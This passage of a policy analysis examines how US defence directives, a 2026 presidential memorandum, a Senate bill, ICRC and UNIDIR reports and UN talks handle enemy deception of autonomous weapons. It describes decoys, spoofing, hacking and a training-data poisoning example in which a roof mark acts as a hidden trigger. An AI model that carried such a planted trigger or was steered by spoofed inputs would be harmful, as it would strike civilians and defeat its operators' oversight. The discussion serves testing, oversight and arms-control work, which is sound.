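The next paragraph partly fills the gap. It requires the research chief to work with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), the head of the Pentagon's AI office, on concrete, testable requirements for carrying out the department's AI ethical principles and its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. The most relevant principle, "reliable", calls for testing AI within "explicit, well-defined uses", so much depends on how a programme defines the use. Disguised lorries might fall outside "finding launchers on roads" but would clearly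 fall within "finding launchers on roads where the enemy disguises lorries".

| Task in the 2023 directive | Official | Element of a testable requirement it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and metrics for developmental testing | Research chief | Measure |
| Minimum thresholds of risk and reliability | Research chief | Threshold |
| Testable requirements for carrying out the AI principles | Research chief and CDAO | Measure and threshold, if specific enough |
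| Guidance on testing AI in weapons | CDAO | Test method |
| Standards for realistic operational testing | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Test method |
| Evaluation of weapons under the director's oversight | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Assessor |
| Assessment of key performance parameters | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Threshold |

None of these tasks explicitly includes describing the enemy's knowledge and resources. The directive repeatedly mentions "possible adversary actions", but a tester could satisfy that phrase with either an old decoy or a red team with a copy of the software, and the two tests would give very different results.

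Section 3 of the directive, on testing, requires testers to confirm that a weapon's AI is "robust according to design requirements". Each programme therefore sets the standard for its own weapon, and its design requirements are the most likely source of any numerical limits. One drone programme might allow attacks on 1% of altered lorries and another 20%, and a drone that met either limit would satisfy the requirement. If a programme set no limit for altered lorries, its testers would have no standard to check the drone against in such cases.

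This arrangement makes some sense, because a ship's gun and a drone need different limits. But it creates a conflict of interest, since a programme manager who fears a failed test can write an easier requirement. Two other provisions limit the danger. The director of operational testing approves the operational test plans of major programmes and of any others the office chooses to oversee. For weapons that need senior review, the reviewers must also verify that the planned tests meet a "sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement. A reviewer could use that wording to insist on a strict limit for a drone that flies over towns.

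The obvious place for such a limit would be a key performance parameter, which in Pentagon procurement is a characteristic so important that a weapon may have to be redesigned or cancelled if it misses the required value. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs assesses these parameters for autonomous weapons, but the US Department of Defense doesn't require one for resistance to deception. The directive even covers weapons that have no parameter for survivability, a broader quality, and requires the services to test them anyway.

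### Guidance below the directive

The Pentagon published its Responsible AI Pathway, which the directive relies on for its definition of "robust AI", in June 2022. It added a Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023 and a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoDM 5000.101, in December 2024. These documents can help a programme choose a measure and run a sound test, but they are probably too general to set an error rate for any one weapon. That figure would have to appear in the weapon's requirements and test plan, which the Pentagon seldom publishes. The watchdog report that Eisner covered found that programmes don't always follow the guidance closely.

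In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office's staff cut by about half, on the grounds that some of its work was redundant. The 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Testing wouldn't stop, because the military services have their own test organisations. But the services want the weapons, and the office exists to check their work from outside. With fewer people, it will probably have to oversee fewer programmes or look at each one less closely.

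### Testing a weapon again after a change

Section 3 sets specific rules for changes to a weapon after its first operational tests. Testers have to check that a change has not degraded "critical safety features", using automated tools such as simulations where feasible. They also look for new "operating states", each a variable or set of variables that describes the weapon's status, such as searching, tracking or attacking. A state transition matrix describes how the weapon can move from one state to another. Each new or revised state needs additional testing, and a change to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole weapon.

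These rules suit changes to conventional software, such as adding a mode that lets a drone attack without first circling its target. They suit retraining less well. If engineers retrained the drone to ignore lorries carrying drainpipes, it would still search, track and attack in the same order, so the matrix could stay the same even though the drone attacked different objects. The new version might spare lorries with drainpipes but attack lorries with ladders, which the old version had left alone.

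The Congressional Research Service says that machine learning, for example, can change a system's operating state and so trigger new tests. This reading is sensible, but the directive's definition is vague enough that a programme could argue otherwise. It would still have a general duty to test "any further changes", but would have more room to decide that a short simulation was enough.

Another rule requires tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This is useful against an enemy who keeps inventing decoys. The directive doesn't define "rapidly", but the requirement would be easy to make testable. The department could, for example, require a programme to retrain its model on an unfamiliar decoy and pass a fresh trial within ten days.

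### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, mainly orders faster adoption of AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum and tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term.

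The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including circumstances outside the intended operating conditions. Including those circumstances improves on the ethical principle that calls for testing within defined uses, because an enemy will try to push a weapon outside those uses. But the definition doesn't specify the level of performance, so a model that recognised only 20% of launchers in sunshine, in rain and under attack would meet it. The definition also doesn't mention an opponent, although the memorandum covers "adversarial attacks" in its definition of incident response.

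Controllability means being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", but the definition sets no time limit. If a missile that nobody can contact hits a decoy, its operators could watch the result and hold back the next missile, which might count as corrective action even though it came too late for the first. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, a former responsible-AI chief at the National Security Agency (NSA), calls the memorandum's standard "precise" and takes it to mean that operators can cut off a system the moment it goes wrong, which is stricter than the definitions require. Nguyen argues more convincingly that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it.

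One clause requires agencies to ensure, by contract "or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. The clause makes more sense as a rule for suppliers, since almost no weapon could meet it literally when an enemy has a jammer or a good decoy. Nguyen interprets it as a ban on suppliers' "kill switches". The Pentagon had recently fought with Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. A contract that stops a supplier from switching off a model would not protect the model from an enemy's decoys.

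The White House also gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, which the secretary must then review every year. The director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, the latter acting through the NSA's director, had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI. The president's science adviser and the national cyber director review the methods before any publication.

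The second order could supply a test method that other teams can repeat, but it doesn't set pass marks. The choice of agency may also affect which threats the methods cover. The NSA gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects government networks, and the memorandum defines AI security as confidentiality, integrity and availability, the traditional goals of cybersecurity. An agency with those strengths might write excellent tests against intrusion but give less attention to physical decoys such as painted lorries. However, the memorandum calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and a range would suit tests with such decoys.

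The new directive was due a month before the test methods, so its drafters couldn't count on having the finished methods to refer to. They can correct this in the 2027 annual review.

Other parts of the memorandum could increase or reduce the risk from deception. It encourages agencies to adapt commercial and open-source models and share them across many missions. An enemy can download an open-source model and test decoys on it, and a decoy that fools one mission's software may also fool another's. The memorandum also calls for several suppliers, which could limit the damage from a flaw in any one model if agencies used different models for similar weapons.

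### Whether the Pentagon has revised the directive

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex. Without a public text, nobody outside the government can compare any revised wording on enemy countermeasures with the 2023 directive.

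The annual review is a significant change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle. More than ten years passed between the first two editions. But the White House ties the review to the changing capabilities of AI systems and doesn't mention changes in enemy countermeasures. The Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy of this kind could be outdated within six months, and that the discussion had to include what adversaries were doing. A yearly review would be too slow to respond to individual decoys in a war, but it could check whether weapons programmes were keeping up with enemy countermeasures.

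The revision is also likely to address definitions. CSIS wants the department to treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The directive currently covers only weapon systems, so it seems to exclude software that analyses images and recommends targets to a planner, unless that software is part of a weapon. An enemy who fooled such software could cause a missile that worked perfectly to hit the wrong building. A broader definition would bring the software under the directive's requirement for robust AI, though that requirement would still need a numerical standard.

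### Incidents that an adversary causes on purpose

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask whether the department had assessed if adversaries "seek to use autonomous weapons incidents" to deprive American forces of access to allied territory, and requested any such assessment. Gallego also asked how the department was balancing rapid adoption against that danger, and whether it briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory. Gallego had received no answers when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week, but the deadline of 26 June had not yet passed.

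The letter says the directive ensures that weapons are "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation". This gives the directive too much credit, because the 2023 text doesn't establish what is suitable. But Gallego's questions describe what a particular enemy wants, which the directive doesn't do. Most tests of deception assume that the enemy is trying to protect its own launchers or waste American missiles. A foreign intelligence service that wanted a scandal might instead put a rack of drainpipes on a delivery lorry near an allied base and wait for a drone to pass.

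An error rate that is tolerable in battle could be far too high against this opponent. Suppose the drone attacks 1% of altered lorries, and the foreign service can arrange 200 passes with different lorries. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or 87%. For that chance to fall below 1%, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000 or lower. Testers would need about 60,000 error-free passes to show this with 95% confidence.

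No programme is likely to fly that many. A red team could instead try to make the drone attack one friendly or civilian vehicle, and the testers could record how much time and money this took. If a few people managed it in a week, commanders would have good reason to keep the drone away from an ally's roads, whatever its average error rate. They could also let it carry live weapons only in areas where an ally had cleared the traffic, and they can impose both limits before a flight.

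### The Senate's defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee took up some of the same problems in its draft of the annual defence authorisation act for 2027, completed on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the directive's senior review process into law and make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries" and are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures".

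Those phrases come almost word for word from the directive. Making them law would stop a defence secretary from deleting them, but wouldn't make them more precise. The committee would also give the test office more responsibility in the same year that the Pentagon proposed to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

The draft is more specific about human control. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them and intervene in or end an attack, and include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. A missile that nobody can contact after launch would be much harder to justify under the draft than under the directive. Horowitz considers such a missile compatible with current policy, but he told NOTUS that Congress could usefully put the human role in decisions about force into law. The committee doesn't seem hostile to autonomous weapons in general, since it urged the Pentagon to "maximize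 uses" of the technology.

Two of its less prominent provisions may do more to expose deception. One would require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. A record of what USS Jarrett's Phalanx was tracking in 1991 might have shown whether it malfunctioned or locked on to chaff. The other provision would create a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they usually outnumber accidents. If operators had stopped the drone from attacking nine lorries with drainpipes before it hit a tenth, those nine reports could have prompted a software change or a ban on flights over that road.

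The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS covered it in June, and its provisions do not appear to have become law by early December. One small piece of indirect evidence concerns the draft's call for a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. On 30 November, officials setting up a similar command were still planning for the possibility that Congress would pass no legislation for it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The final act may leave out some of the draft's provisions, because a committee draft can change on the floor and in negotiations with the House of Representatives.

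### The case for faster fielding

The Pentagon's leaders argue that slow testing is dangerous. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued a strategy for "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying the department now treats barriers in areas such as testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He set up a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can waive requirements not set by statute and refer other obstacles to the deputy secretary.

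There is a good argument for fielding drones sooner. Soldiers who wait two years for a drone may have to do its job themselves, and some may die doing it. Two more years of trials also wouldn't reveal decoys that the enemy invents later. Units that field a few drones early, with tight limits on where the drones can attack, may learn about new decoys sooner than a test centre would. The directive partly reflects this reasoning, because it calls for weapons that engineers can correct quickly.

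But an army learns about decoys from early fielding only if someone records the errors and can stop the drones while engineers fix them. Early fielding also doesn't justify skipping cheap, fast tests. Flying a drone over 300 altered lorries might take a few weeks, and a commander could use the result to decide whether to begin with 10 drones or 1,000. If delay counts as an operational risk, then sending 1,000 drones that nobody has tested against a disguised lorry should count as one too.

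The waiver team also shows why it matters whether a safeguard is in the directive or in a statute. Federal law requires operational testing before a major weapon goes into full production, and the team can't waive that. But the law doesn't cover many cheap drones, because they are not major programmes. The directive's senior reviews and its requirement for robust AI are not statutory, and it is unclear whether the team can waive them. The directive lets only the deputy secretary waive senior review and provides no waiver for its testing rules. If the Senate's draft became law, the team could not waive the review process.

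The Pentagon's reorganisation may open another gap. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and Vincent reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. It is meant to bring cheap uncrewed weapons into service quickly, and its planners want authority to buy them. The 2023 directive makes the military services, the special operations command and the defence agencies responsible for designing robust AI. Other combatant commands appear mainly as users of weapons built by others. The directive's general testing policy would still apply to the new command. But unless a revision also gives it responsibility for robust design, the command could buy armed drones without an explicit duty to make their AI resistant to spoofing.

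## Unpredictability and data vulnerability in ICRC and UNIDIR analyses

American policy mostly treats enemy deception as a cause of failures that testing and design should reduce. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also sees it as part of a legal problem. The law of war requires commanders to judge whether an attack is lawful before launching it, and they can't do this if they can't foresee what the weapon will strike. The ICRC therefore wants states to ban "unpredictable" autonomous weapons and limit the rest. Researchers at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) have studied how faulty data makes such weapons fail in ways nobody foresaw.

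### What predictability means

ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which followed a meeting with technical experts, distinguishes narrow predictability, which is knowing how a system works, from broad predictability, which is knowing what the outcome will be in particular circumstances. An anti-personnel landmine can be highly predictable in the narrow sense, because it explodes when anything over a certain weight presses on it. It can also be very reliable. But the soldier who buries it doesn't know who will step on it, or when, so its effects are unpredictable in the broad sense.

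Reliability is how consistently a system works as intended. Explainability is people's ability to find out why it produced a particular output. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a report on transparency in military AI, treats predictability, reliability and explainability as different dimensions of transparency. Robustness is a fourth property, which concerns how a system performs when conditions change. A weapon can have any one of these properties without the other three.

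| Property | A weapon that has only this property |
|---|---|
| Predictability | A drone finds missile launchers by day but attacks any parked lorry after sunset. Its users know this will happen every night, but its engineers can't find out why. |
| Reliability | An anti-radar drone finds and hits a radar on 99 flights out of 100. Its users can't tell which radar it will hit, nobody can explain its software's choices, and a cheap decoy transmitter would fool it. |
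| Explainability | A gun follows a short list of written rules, so engineers can trace the reason for every shot. But its worn-out radar fails at random, and more often in rain. |
| Robustness | A cheap drone finds a launcher on six flights out of ten, whether it meets sunshine, rain or decoys. Nobody can explain the failures or tell beforehand which flights will fail. |

UNIDIR's 2020 report *The Black Box, Unlocked* similarly distinguishes two kinds of predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs in the field as it did in tests, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions. The report also treats understanding as dependent on the person as well as the machine. An engineer may understand a drone that the sergeant launching it does not, and the sergeant's understanding matters more in deciding whether to use it on a particular road.

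### From foresight to a ban on unpredictable weapons

ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the fullest version of the legal argument. It starts from the principle that the law binds people, not machines. Commanders must attack only military targets, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and take all feasible precautions. With most weapons, a commander can apply these duties to a chosen target, but the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the particular target, time or place. The ICRC concludes that before activating the weapon, the user must assess every strike it might make over the whole area and period in which it will be active.

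A commander using a drone that hunts missile launchers would have to consider everything on the roads that might trigger an attack. This requires some knowledge of the drone's sensors and its target profile, the general description an object must match before the drone will strike it. The ICRC also expects users to understand the risk of errors, including errors caused by tampering, and how the weapon reacts to spoofing and other countermeasures.

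If users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects, the ICRC considers using it "tantamount to blind firing". A weapon with this defect in its normal or expected use would be indiscriminate by nature, and customary law already forbids such weapons. A weapon that is predictable only in some places could be lawful there and unlawful elsewhere.

For weapons that users can predict well enough, the ICRC proposes limits that reduce the number of possible outcomes:

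- They should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.
- They should operate for a limited time, in a limited area, and with a limited number of strikes.
- Users should activate them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person should be able to supervise them and switch them off in time, as far as this is feasible. Where it isn't, the weapon needs an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself.

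Some of these limits work better than others against deception. The limit on targets mainly prevents honest mistakes. In the ICRC's example, a weapon that looks for a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, while one that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. But the limit does little to protect a lorry disguised as a launcher, because the lorry matches even a profile that covers only launchers. Keeping the drone away from civilians is more effective, since striking a decoy in an empty area wastes a missile but kills no civilians. Supervision helps only if the operator can recognise the disguise and communicate with the drone.

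The self-destruct provision means the ICRC does not demand a live link to every weapon. However, it argues that commanders may have to use an available alternative if it would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike.

The ICRC has called for international limits on autonomous weapons since 2015, but at first left open whether they should be law, policy or shared practice. In May 2021 the ICRC (2021) recommended binding rules, including bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. It kept to this position in 2026. In a March position paper, the ICRC (2026) repeated that users can't determine in advance who or what an autonomous weapon will strike. In August, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Gisel, an ICRC official, had stressed that the organisation did not want to ban every autonomous weapon. The same month, in a working paper for the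 UN talks in Geneva, the ICRC (2026) asked states to add to their draft text the ban on targeting people and the rule limiting targets to inherently military objects. In November the ICRC's president, Spoljaric (2026), told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

### Complexity carries most of the argument

The ICRC's 2019 report attributes unpredictability mainly to a weapon's interaction with its surroundings and the opacity of machine learning, so the ICRC's case for human control doesn't depend on enemy deception. Spoofing "amplifies the core problems", according to the executive summary. The report cites researchers who printed a 3D turtle that software classified as a rifle, and warns that such problems would be much worse in war, where users should assume that the enemy is always trying to deceive their weapons. But its conclusions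 on the sources of unpredictability leave spoofing out.

The ICRC's 2021 position relies even less on the threat from adversaries. The ICRC justified its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons by citing the variety of targets and environments and the difficulty of understanding machine learning. Elsewhere, the background paper mentions hacking as one way a remote-controlled weapon might start attacking by itself. It mentions jamming only as a reason armies want autonomous weapons.

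By 2025 the ICRC was giving enemy action more prominence. It argued that hacking, spoofing and countermeasures, along with unforeseen interactions between systems, make autonomous weapons "inherently less reliable" in war than in peacetime. It also added the duty to understand how a weapon reacts to deception. Yet the paper's final recommendations mention only "any risk of error or malfunction", and its examples of weapons likely to be unpredictable are those that use machine learning and certain swarms. Nearly all of the ICRC's reasons for the two bans would still apply if enemies never used decoys.

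The ICRC's argument also relies less than Scharre's on a person catching the error. The law requires people to make a judgment before the attack, even if they do nothing afterwards. The 2019 report calls supervision a minimum requirement but "no panacea", because operators may trust the machine too much, lack information or have too little time. The ICRC suggests that a person could check the software's classification against live video, which should help catch errors such as mistaking a turtle for a rifle. It adds that some adversarial images may fool people too.

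### How data fails

UNIDIR's researchers pay more attention to the data itself. *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kostopoulos, 2019) follows data through its creation, collection, organisation and use, and discusses adversaries' threats to its integrity. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) examines how data problems cause failures in military autonomous systems. According to UNIDIR (2021), a system needs data that is complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data used to develop and test it. All four conditions are hard to meet in war, partly because the enemy has an interest in undermining them.

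Incomplete data is often the easiest problem to notice. Smoke may hide half of a lorry from the launcher-hunting drone, or a jammer may cut off the drone's navigation signal. Testers can reproduce such gaps by covering the lorry or switching off a sensor, then check that the drone holds its fire. The operator needs to know which gaps the drone can detect, because the software might classify the visible half of a lorry as a complete object of another kind and raise no alarm.

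Data can also shift, meaning that the drone meets conditions unlike those in its training and tests. This can make a good test result misleading even when the drone's software hasn't changed. Suppose the drone attacks 90% of launchers and 1% of ordinary lorries. In a trial with 1,000 of each, it would attack 900 launchers and 10 lorries, so about 99% of its attacks would be correct. On a real road network, perhaps only one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher. Out of 100,000 vehicles, the drone would attack 90 of the 100 launchers and 999 of the 99,900 lorries, so about 92% of its attacks would be mistakes.

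An enemy can cause this kind of shift by hiding most of its launchers, without building any decoys. Testers therefore have to report error rates separately for each kind of vehicle, and commanders need a rough idea of how many launchers are present. A unit that has just destroyed 80 of 100 launchers should expect a larger share of its next attacks to hit the wrong vehicles.

Poisoned data is harder to notice. If someone had added pictures of lorries with a blue diamond on the roof to the training data, all labelled as launchers, the drone might learn to attack any vehicle with that mark. It could still pass thousands of trials with unmarked lorries. Fresh test images from another supplier wouldn't reveal the fault either, unless some happened to include the diamond. The operator would have almost no chance of spotting the problem, because the drone would behave normally until it encountered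 the mark. A more promising precaution is to check where the training data came from and who could alter it. This is a matter of data governance, which Afina's *Bytes and Battles* examines for military AI.

When data is spoofed, the drone's training may be sound and its sensors may work perfectly, but the enemy controls what the sensors receive. Testers need a red team to check for spoofing, and operators need a second source of information, such as a report from someone near the road.

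Hacking can corrupt data at any of these points and also affect the controls. UNIDIR's 2017 study of autonomous weapons and cyber operations brought this subject into a debate that had concentrated on physical weapons. An intruder might change the drone's target list, falsify the picture on the operator's screen or block the command to stop. A human supervisor who depends on the same network could therefore be unable to detect or correct an error.

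Holland Michel concludes that autonomous systems will have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". UNIDIR's more recent *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) raises the same general concern, warning that poor, scarce or biased data may lead to unpredictable outcomes, including breaches of international law.

### Fallible weapons and unpredictable ones

If every autonomous system can fail in ways that are impossible to anticipate, a strict demand for predictability would rule out every such system. The ICRC doesn't want that, so it has to distinguish a weapon that sometimes errs from one whose effects are too uncertain to judge.

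The law tolerates some error. Gunners can't say where each artillery shell will land, but they know roughly how far shells stray and can decide whether a village is too close. A drone may also make mistakes at a predictable rate. If it wrongly attacks 1% of lorries and there are 50 in the area, the commander can expect a wrong attack on average every second mission. That risk may well be unacceptable, but the commander has enough information to assess it.

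An undiscovered weakness is different, because the commander cannot learn from test results whether the enemy has already found a disguise that works every time. The vulnerability then seems to make the weapon unpredictable in something like the ICRC's sense, unless a limit on its use keeps the possible harm small. For example, a drone with four missiles can make at most four wrong strikes, whatever the enemy has discovered. The commander still has to ask whether four wrong strikes would be lawful, but can answer that without knowing the disguise.

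The ICRC paper requires users to have only "a reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects and to account for reasonably foreseeable changes. An enemy's use of decoys is foreseeable, but a new decoy design may not be. But the paper also sets a stricter standard, calling it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it. Because nobody can list every object that might fool an image classifier, this standard, taken literally, would forbid almost any use of one outside an empty area, which may be close to what the ICRC intends.

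Paul Scharre, commenting on the 2021 position, expected the debate to turn to the meaning of "unpredictable autonomous weapon" (Defense One, 2021). One unsettled point is when a weapon has to be predictable. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes the proposed ban as covering weapons that are unpredictable "either by design or during use". A drone that passed every review could still count as unpredictable during use if its user sent it against an enemy whose decoys nobody had studied.

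The strongest challenge to the ICRC comes from ordinary weapons. False satellite signals can divert a guided bomb, and smoke can hide a target from a laser-guided one. The ICRC uses these cases to show that users must understand how any weapon responds to countermeasures, but it doesn't propose to ban guided bombs. If deception doesn't make them unpredictable, it isn't obvious why it should do so for a drone. (The Exocets that flew through chaff in 1982 don't settle this, because the ICRC counts certain anti-ship missiles as autonomous weapons.)

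One difference between a guided bomb and an autonomous drone is that the bomb's user has chosen a target. A false signal can make the bomb miss, perhaps with terrible results, but it will fall once, within reach of its release point. A decoy can lead the drone to attack something where there was no target, and the drone may search for hours and strike several times. This distinction is strong for drones that roam widely. It is much weaker for an autonomous weapon that flies for two minutes and carries one warhead, which has fewer possible outcomes than a long-range missile with a spoofed receiver.

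Engineers also understand bomb guidance better than image classifiers. They can calculate how far a given false signal will push a bomb off course, but not how a new pattern of paint will affect a classifier. When nobody is trying to interfere, users can learn from experience what a system does without understanding how it works, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism. That is a fair point against the ICRC's suspicion of opaque software. But past results are a poorer guide against an enemy who keeps inventing new tricks, and knowing how the software recognises a launcher becomes much more useful. Deception is therefore a stronger reason to distrust machine learning than the ICRC's papers make it out to be.

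People are also fallible and easy to deceive, and supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines may comply with the law better than soldiers do. The ICRC rejects this comparison because people use both autonomous and non-autonomous weapons. It asks instead whether people cause less harm with weapons whose targets they choose or with weapons whose targets they don't. This is a better comparison, but the ICRC then asserts the answer, claiming that autonomous weapons make every existing difficulty worse. A pilot who has three seconds to identify a vehicle through cloud has little real choice over the target. Trials could compare that pilot with a drone, using the same decoys for both, and the result might depend on the decoy.

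### Limits without numbers

Neither organisation proposes a measurable limit on how easily an enemy can deceive a weapon. The ICRC requires effects that users can "sufficiently" predict, and its "reasonable degree of certainty" is about as vague as the "sufficient confidence" in American policy. States would apply the standard through their own legal reviews of new weapons. A weapon that fails a review should not enter service, but the reviewers would have to decide themselves how many errors are too many.

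The ICRC recognised this difficulty in a 2019 report. It asked whether a self-driving car's software should need 99.9% confidence that it has detected a pedestrian, rather than 94%, and how anyone could be certain of reaching that level when every such figure is an estimate. The ICRC recommended that standards for human control over weapons be at least as strict as civilian ones, and pointed to rules for industrial robots and aircraft autopilots, but it didn't convert any of these rules into a figure for weapons. In 2025 it doubted that probabilities could be enough for complex swarms, arguing that a commander with only a probability distribution could hardly anticipate the effects. If that argument applied to all weapons, no trial could show that a weapon was predictable, because trials produce only probabilities.

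UNIDIR's four conditions for good data would be easier to measure. A tester could record what share of a drone's images are too obscured to use, or how far the mix of vehicles on a road differs from the mix in the drone's training data. UNIDIR doesn't set a threshold for either, so someone still has to decide how much error to accept. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article on *Known Unknowns*, explains that building such machines means accepting some errors without knowing what they will be.

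The ICRC's limits on time, area and number of strikes are more promising. The ICRC gives no figures for these either, but it cites as a model the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which does include figures. The convention bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, except those that contain fewer than ten, each designed to detect and engage a single target and able to destroy and deactivate itself. An inspector can check the number of bombs by counting them. A rule that an autonomous weapon may make no more than four strikes in 30 minutes would be just as easy to check, and unlike an error rate, it would still limit the number of strikes if the enemy found a decoy that always worked.

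## Hacking and data spoofing in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

States could write limits like the ICRC's into a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2019 they agreed that they should consider safeguards "against hacking or data spoofing" when developing or acquiring autonomous weapons. Later drafts did little to develop this point. The December 2025 draft, which states took into their final year of talks, doesn't mention hacking or spoofing.

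### How the expert group decides

The CCW parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, and it has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite the name, any party can take part. The ICRC, universities and campaign groups may speak but have no part in decisions. The group works by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block a text.

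From 2024 to 2026 the group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political declaration. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the task as "nothing less, but also nothing more" at the opening of the final session on 31 August, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

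Decision by consensus favours wording that no state will oppose. If a draft set a maximum error rate, every state with a weapon near that rate would have a reason to object. An undefined adjective such as "appropriate" gives them much less to object to.

### The guiding principle, word by word

The group wrote the hacking clause in August 2018 as part of a list of ten "possible guiding principles". In 2019 it added an eleventh, on interaction between people and machines, and left the hacking clause essentially unchanged. The CCW parties endorsed the whole list that November.

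It lists four things that "should be considered" when "developing or acquiring new weapons systems": physical security, "appropriate non-physical safeguards (including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing)", the risk that terrorists will acquire the weapons, and the risk of proliferation.

The clause doesn't specify who should consider spoofing. States are the obvious candidates because they endorsed the clause, but a manufacturer develops a weapon and a ministry acquires it, so each could assume the other had dealt with the risk.

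"Developing or acquiring" covers only the period before a weapon enters service, and "new" leaves out weapons that armed forces already own, such as the Phalanx. The clause therefore doesn't cover a decoy that an enemy invents in the second month of a war. A neighbouring principle extends risk assessment to the "deployment cycle" but doesn't mention an enemy.

The clause is also vague about what should be considered. It doesn't define "data spoofing", and it places the problem under cybersecurity, which can't stop most decoys. The word "appropriate" leaves open how strong the safeguards must be.

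The clause is very hard to breach. "Should" makes it a recommendation, whereas the principle on legal reviews of weapons uses "must", and "considered" doesn't require anyone to act. A ministry could learn that a rack of drainpipes on a lorry fools its new drone every time, discuss the problem, buy the drone anyway and still have followed the principle. Only a ministry that never thought about the problem would fall short, and nobody is responsible for checking.

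The clause also isn't linked to human control. A separate principle requires people to remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, on the grounds that accountability can't be transferred to a machine. None of the eleven principles gives the danger of deception as a reason for human control, so anyone who cites them for that argument is combining two clauses that the drafters kept separate.

### What the rolling text kept

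The group's 2023 report recommended limiting the types of targets autonomous weapons can engage and the duration, area and scale of their operations. It also recommended training operators. These measures can reduce the harm from a deceived weapon, but they don't require weapons to resist deception.

The "rolling text" is a draft set of elements that in den Bosch introduced in 2024 and revised after each round of talks. *Rolling text* (2025), from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), contains several provisions that bear on enemy interference without naming it.

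| Subject | Wording of 18 December 2025 | Value against deception |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable effects | Prohibits use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law of war requires "in the circumstances of their use" | Could cover an enemy known to use decoys |
| Limits on use | States should restrict target types, duration, area and "the number of engagements" | Caps the harm from a decoy that nobody foresaw |
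| Deactivation | Weapons should be able to be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" destroy or disable themselves | Helps only if a person or the weapon detects the error |
| Changes by the weapon itself | No significant change to mission parameters without a person, "including through real-time machine learning" | Makes it harder for an enemy to teach the weapon new targets |
| Testing | Testing and evaluation, including "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments" | Depends on whether testers simulate an enemy |
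| Data | Measures against "unintended bias", including in data sets | Omits data poisoning, which is deliberate |

Only the provision on foreseeable effects is a prohibition, while the rest list things that states "should" do. The prohibition is promising because an enemy's known habits are part of the circumstances in which a commander uses a weapon. If the enemy is known to disguise lorries as missile launchers and nobody has tested a drone against such lorries, its user can hardly claim to anticipate what it will strike.

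The text doesn't mention reliability. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports in its *CCW Report* that some participants in consultations on the December text complained about the removal of earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability.

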